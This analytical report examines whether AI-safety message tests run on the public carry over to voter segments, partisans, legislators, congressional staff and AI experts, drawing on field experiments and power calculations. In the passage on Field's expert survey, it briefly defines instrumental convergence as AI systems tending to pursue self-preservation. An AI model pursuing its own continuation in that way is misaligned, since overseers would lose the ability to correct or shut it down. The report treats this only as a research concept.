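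To find out, the organisation would have to randomly assign both texts and a placebo within each segment, then compare the present-harm text's lead in the two segments. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, detecting a 6-point difference between the leads with 80 percent power takes about 2,180 readers of each text in each segment. The average segment contains one person in 20, so the organisation would have to screen about 87,000 people to find enough readers. Even a 6-point difference might not justify two leaflets, because if the lead were 6 points in one segment and zero in the other, the present-harm text would still be at least as good as the other text in both.

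The organisation would also need a way to identify these people. Mailing lists don't record how someone answered 15 questions about AI and the world, so the organisation would have to guess from age, occupation or reading habits, and would send some people the wrong leaflet.

### Liberals, conservatives and AI executives

The dial groups run by Engagious had no control group, so they can't establish that warnings from AI executives persuade liberals but not conservatives.

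A proper test would randomly assign liberals and conservatives to read a warning from the executives, the same warning without their names, an account of the Hugging Face incident, or a placebo. Comparing the first two would show whether the names affected responses. Brodeur and colleagues similarly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI and the environment. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, detecting a 6-point difference between their responses would take about 4,360 people per version, or roughly 17,400 in all.

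Liberals and conservatives may not need separate scripts, even if the claim about executives is true. Suppose the executives' warning raises concern by 4 points among liberals and zero among conservatives, while the Hugging Face story raises it by 5 points among liberals and 4 among conservatives. The story is then the better choice for both. After its August groups, Engagious also recommended one narrative for both ideologies. The narrative begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face incident and then to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations.

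Engagious did notice some differences. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and the claim that AI is dehumanising scored slightly better with liberals. An organisation can often put both points in the same text. It needs separate texts only if a point that attracts one group puts the other off, or if there is no room for both.

### Choosing people, channels and messengers

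Campaigners often use "targeting" to mean any decision about who hears what from whom. Tailoring the argument to the audience is only one of these decisions, and the others can be worthwhile even when tailoring isn't. The group in Oregon that mailed pro-choice voters chose its recipients carefully, then sent them all the same news about their senator. An AI organisation could similarly focus on people who haven't heard its argument, or on supporters who haven't yet called anyone.

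The channel affects who pays attention. The same article could appear in a union newsletter and a church magazine, and reach readers who would throw away a leaflet. The messenger's effect is harder to judge. Canvassers who shared a voter's race, gender or age were not reliably more persuasive, but a well-known politician might be, because voters also take a politician's name as a sign of where a party stands.

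A test of one decision is therefore weak evidence about the others. If the organisation sends conservatives a text about China signed by a Republican senator, and liberals a text about jobs signed by a union leader, a better result than usual could come from the argument, the signature or both. Recipients can also compare the two versions online. If the texts seem to contradict each other, the organisation may lose more trust than it gained by tailoring.

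### When party leaders take sides

Party leaders could widen the differences between audiences. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Donald Trump signed an order seeking a national AI framework that would be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies. If voters came to believe that Republican leaders oppose safety tests and Democratic leaders support them, the gap in baseline support would probably grow from the 20 points in the organisation's invented test to 30 or 40.

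If party leaders take sides on AI, the texts might still work in both parties. In the exchange about Coppock's research, Druckman cites Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), who found that people remained open to arguments even when their own party's leader took the other side. In the climate experiment, however, partisan identity limited the effect of scientific consensus. AI could follow either pattern, and a test run before the leaders took sides might no longer predict how well the texts work.

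Once voters know a leader's position, naming the leader in a leaflet probably won't have much further effect, but, as Little points out, a campaign can keep offering new information.

To prepare, the staff could accurately tell a random half of the participants from each party where their party's leaders stand before showing them a text or the placebo. If support falls in one party but the same text still ranks first in both, the organisation can keep using one leaflet. It would have reason to print two only if learning the leaders' positions reversed the texts' ranking in one party and a second test confirmed the reversal.

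## Do results from the public apply to officials and experts?

The organisation's invented message test measured what members of the public think about safety tests for AI. A few hundred legislators would decide whether to require the safety tests. Their staff would advise them, company leaders and technical experts would tell them whether the tests could work, and civil servants would write the detailed rules. Political scientists call people with this kind of influence elites, though definitions vary. *Online Supporting Information for How Responsive are Political Elites?* counts all government officials as elites, from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats, which leaves out the people who build and study AI.

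An organisation can influence policy by persuading elites directly, with a briefing or a letter, or by persuading the public and hoping that officials respond. A survey of the public is useful for the direct route only if elites react to messages much as other people do, and for the indirect route only if officials notice what the public thinks and act on it.

### Do officials react like everyone else?

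In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both the public and an elite sample, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. For each of 162 treatments, he compared the effect on elites with the effect on the public. The effects differed significantly in 39 cases, and in only 19 (12 percent) after he corrected for the number of tests.

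Kertzer also compared elite and public attitudes on foreign policy. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across survey years. It was higher after he adjusted for demographic traits, reaching 0.90 in one year. Much of the difference in attitudes may therefore come from who becomes an official rather than from holding office.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the main result but doubted how much it shows. They dropped placebos and non-political treatments and combined similar ones, which raised the share of significant gaps to 23 percent. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. A treatment that affects neither group produces no gap between them, so it counts as evidence that the groups are alike. The effects on the two groups differed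 significantly for 43 percent of the treatments that moved the public and 63 percent of those that moved elites.

Those two percentages probably exaggerate the differences because of the winner's curse. Elite samples are usually small, so selecting the treatments with significant effects also selects for cases where chance widened the gap.

Small samples can also hide real differences between officials and the public. Suppose researchers test a text on 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, with half of each group reading a placebo. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the difference between the text's effects on the two groups has a standard error of about 10.5 points. That difference would have to be about 29 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and most messages' effects are far smaller than that.

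An organisation without evidence of its own can reasonably start from results from the public. It should be less confident that they apply to an official who differs from the public in a way that is relevant to the message.

### Reasons for officials to react differently

Officials and experts differ from the public in what they already know. A committee chair who has attended 20 briefings on AI will learn little from another leaflet. Their interests can differ too. An executive whose company would have to pay for safety tests has a reason to resist the argument for them. And unlike survey respondents, legislators have to defend their choices to party leaders, donors and constituents.

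Staff summaries can make a letter's wording irrelevant. If an aide reduces a two-page letter to "wants mandatory safety tests for AI", the legislator reads the same summary whether the letter was about people alive today or unborn generations.

Legislators also care who is talking to them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about bills, and a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. The staff member's briefings raised legislators' public support for the bills by an estimated 4 percentage points, while the veteran's had no detectable effect.

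Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the comparison involved one staff member and one campaigner, and the staff member may have been better at briefings. Comparing framings with one text for each has the same weakness.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. None of the emails had a detectable effect. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, which suggests that legislators rarely post such tweets. This result doesn't show that the information failed to change their minds.

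A message can only work in a meeting if officials agree to meet, and that may depend on who asks. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a field experiment in which a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were more willing to attend when the organisation revealed that those members were campaign donors.

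### AI messages sent to legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, which contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and emphasised either ethics or technological competition. One story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

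Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the background email. The ethical and economic emails did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) also reports that this was true regardless of party.

The test measured attention, not persuasion. A legislator may click on a story about facial recognition and still oppose regulating it, and in many offices the person clicking was probably an aide. The test also can't show that stories and expert information work equally well. If 10 percent of offices responded to the background email, the response rate for stories would be 0.6 percentage points higher than for expert information, with an interval from about −1.3 to 2.5. Stories could therefore have been anywhere from a tenth less engaging than expert information to a fifth more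 engaging.

Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with the emails, much as newcomers at the Harvard event changed their estimates most. Far fewer offices are new to the subject in 2026, so the same emails might get a weaker response.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, tested a message closer to the organisation's long-future text. They surveyed 1,028 elected county, municipal and township officials, about half in 2022 and half in 2023. A randomly chosen group read that some children born in their community today might be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's overall effect on the country until 2100, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

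Ratings were 0.12 higher with the prompt, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.27. The prompt may have had no effect or made officials slightly more optimistic, but it almost certainly didn't make them much more worried. Thinking about the next generation's lifetime is apparently not alarming by itself, but the prompt never mentioned a danger from AI, so a text about extinction could have a different effect.

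Officials' opinions changed much more between the two surveys. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. The 18-point overall rise is far too large to be due to chance in samples of about 500. No message test described so far changed support for an AI policy by that much.

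More than half of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. In that respect they were more like the public than like specialists, so a test on the public is more likely to be a fair guide to how they would react. The same may not be true of members of a congressional committee on technology.

### AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is the closest thing to a message test on technical experts. Its author, Severin Field, asked AI researchers and engineers how much they agreed with nine statements before and after they read one of three warnings or a more neutral magazine article. Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks rose slightly, but none of the readings had a clear effect. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

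Field's sample was too small to establish that. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, a comparison of two texts would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1 point. Also asking the experts the same question before the reading might reduce the detectable difference to half a point. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised the public's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28, so Field could easily have missed an effect of that size on experts.

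Field also found that 63 percent of the experts had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could equally be that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. Researchers could test this by explaining the idea to a random half of a larger sample.

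The experts' written comments may be more useful to the organisation than their ratings. One complained that a reading's argument would "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another compared it to discredited predictions based on counting transistors. Most of the public wouldn't raise these objections. A text that relies on a steep graph could therefore do well with the public and badly with engineers, even if both groups care equally about the danger.

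Experts also start from different opinions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging AI overall. The study measured existing opinions, so it doesn't show that experts are harder to persuade. The results suggest testing a text that argues that the benefits of AI depend on safety.

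None of these experiments tested the leaders of AI companies. Several have already signed a public warning about extinction, so they hardly need another explanation of the danger. Their support for mandatory tests probably depends more on the cost and whether their competitors would have to run them too.

### What officials believe the public wants

The indirect route depends on officials' beliefs about public opinion, and those beliefs are often wrong. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used 3,765 survey responses from American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, collected in 2012 and 2014. It compared the politicians' guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates from large public surveys. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, by more than 20 points on gun control.

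*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) found similar errors among 101 senior congressional staff. Of those surveyed, 91 percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Party loyalty also affected their guesses. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated that support.

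Both teams suspect that officials generalise from the people they hear from. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. Congressional aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups made larger errors. In an experiment, aides judged letters from businesses to be more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people.

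The same thing could happen with AI, because companies that oppose safety tests can afford far more lobbying than most of the tests' supporters. But neither survey covered AI, and the direction of the error can vary by subject. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that foreign policy elites think the public is more isolationist than it is, and underestimate how much people respond to the views of international organisations. An official may therefore dismiss a survey showing that people would support an AI treaty, or that an international organisation's endorsement would win them over.

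### Does showing officials the polls help?

An organisation could send legislators its survey results, but the evidence is divided on whether this works. Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

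Kalla and Porter (2020) invited more than 2,000 state legislators to view an online dashboard of opinion in their districts. Only about one in ten looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

The two experiments measured different things under different conditions. In New Mexico, each legislator received one result about an imminent vote, on a subject where they probably had few other signs of public opinion. The dashboard covered familiar controversies and took some effort to open. Because 11 percent of those invited looked at it, even a 10-point improvement among them would average about 1 point across everyone invited. It seems sensible to send a single figure for each district, shortly before a vote, in a form that an aide can read in ten seconds. This approach has not been tested for AI.

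Correcting a legislator's mistaken belief may also leave their position unchanged. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Adam Thal reports that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles, but that telling politicians the true figures barely changes their opinions.

Calls from constituents may influence legislators more than polls do. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls changed how legislators voted. Congressional aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that their offices log every call, email and letter, and often use the totals when advising on a bill. A 6-point rise in public support will not appear in those totals unless it leads people to contact the offices.

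In the earlier example, a message raised the share of people who call a senator from 0.3 to 0.36 percent. With an increase of that size, the organisation would have to reach 60,000 constituents to generate 36 extra calls. If 4 percent of its existing supporters would call when asked, it could get the same number by asking 900 of them. When an organisation wants to put pressure on a single office, a list of local supporters may be more useful than a persuasive leaflet.

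### When the public follows its leaders

Influence also runs from officials to the public. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people build their opinions from the messages that reach them, most of which come from politicians, experts and other elites. People who follow politics closely receive more of these messages, but are also better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties.

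Zaller's account predicts that when elites agree, the people who pay most attention move furthest towards the shared position. When elites divide by party, it predicts that attentive Republicans and Democrats move apart, while people who pay little attention change less. For example, if party leaders divided over AI safety tests, support could fall from 40 to 30 percent among Republicans and rise from 60 to 70 percent among Democrats. Average support could stay at 50 percent, but a Republican senator would have a new reason to vote against the tests.

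Experiments on party cues support part of this account. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) told some respondents that the parties were far apart on an issue and others that they were closer together. Those who heard that the parties were far apart tended to follow their own party even if the other side had the stronger argument, while the rest found the stronger argument more persuasive. But Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that opposition from a party's leader doesn't always stop its supporters from responding to arguments.

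These experiments also share a weakness with other message tests. Researchers tell every respondent where the parties stand, but many people never hear what their leaders think about AI regulation. A survey can therefore overstate the influence of a single announcement, although leaders who repeat their position for months may eventually reach most voters.

Hatz and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic local officials had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but differed more over regulation. If national leaders adopted the same positions, voters in both parties might come to agree that AI is dangerous but still disagree about safety tests. A message that only describes the danger would then do little to increase support for the tests.

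This complicates the indirect route, because some of the public opinion that officials respond to may repeat what officials have said. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators' priorities respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence than other constituents. An organisation that persuades a respected figure in each party could therefore influence both voters and state legislators. But the endorsement could backfire if only one party's figure agrees.

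### The difficulty of testing messages on officials

An organisation could test its texts on officials directly, but there are too few officials for most tests. The table gives the smallest effect that a comparison of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The second and fourth rows use hypothetical sample sizes, and the others use actual ones.

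| Sample | People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Field's AI experts, two of the four readings | 22 | 42 points |
| One response from each of Congress's 535 members | 267 | 12 points |
| Senior congressional staff surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues | 50 | 28 points |
| A tenth of 7,300 state legislative offices | 365 | 10 points |
| Local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues | 514 | 9 points |

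The organisation's present-harm text had an effect of 6 points on the public. A single test would probably not detect an effect of that size among members of Congress, even if every member took part.

In practice, few would take part. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues got responses from about 10 percent of the staff they contacted, and Field's response rate was about the same. Many offices have policies against answering surveys. Those who do respond may be unusually interested in the subject, and this is a bigger problem when testing a text about AI if sceptics delete the invitation.

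An aide may fill in a survey addressed to a legislator, and researchers often can't tell who answered. This is harmless for some purposes, since the same aide might also read an organisation's letter to the legislator. But reporting the aide's reaction as the legislator's own would be a mistake, particularly if the aide has no say in the vote.

Researchers can learn more from a small legislature by varying which bills each member is briefed on. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing roughly 75 legislators on four bills each, drawn at random from a set of 16. He could then compare each legislator's support for those four bills with their support for the other 12. This removes differences between legislators, such as party, from the comparison. An AI organisation could do the same if a legislature was considering several AI bills,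 though a briefing on one might change a legislator's view of the rest.

Studying public records avoids the problem of low response rates. *Regulating AI* (2026) analyses reports by state committees to identify which risks and benefits of AI policymakers consider. The organisation's staff can use such documents to choose arguments that legislators already take seriously, but the documents don't show which argument would change a vote.

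Experiments on officials also raise ethical problems. If aides spent five minutes on each of 7,300 emails, the experiment would take about 600 hours of their time, much of it paid for by taxpayers. Researchers who invent constituents to see how offices reply take attention away from real constituents, and offices that discover the deception may stop answering genuine requests.

Camp and colleagues worked with real lobbyists on bills the lobbyists already cared about, so they didn't have to invent anyone. But an experiment on a real bill can affect the law, and it requires an advocate to withhold a message from some legislators who might have responded to it. In one of their experiments, the lobbyist insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders, so the researchers excluded those leaders. An AI organisation would probably also insist on contacting the senators whose votes it needed most,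 so it would learn least about how those senators respond.
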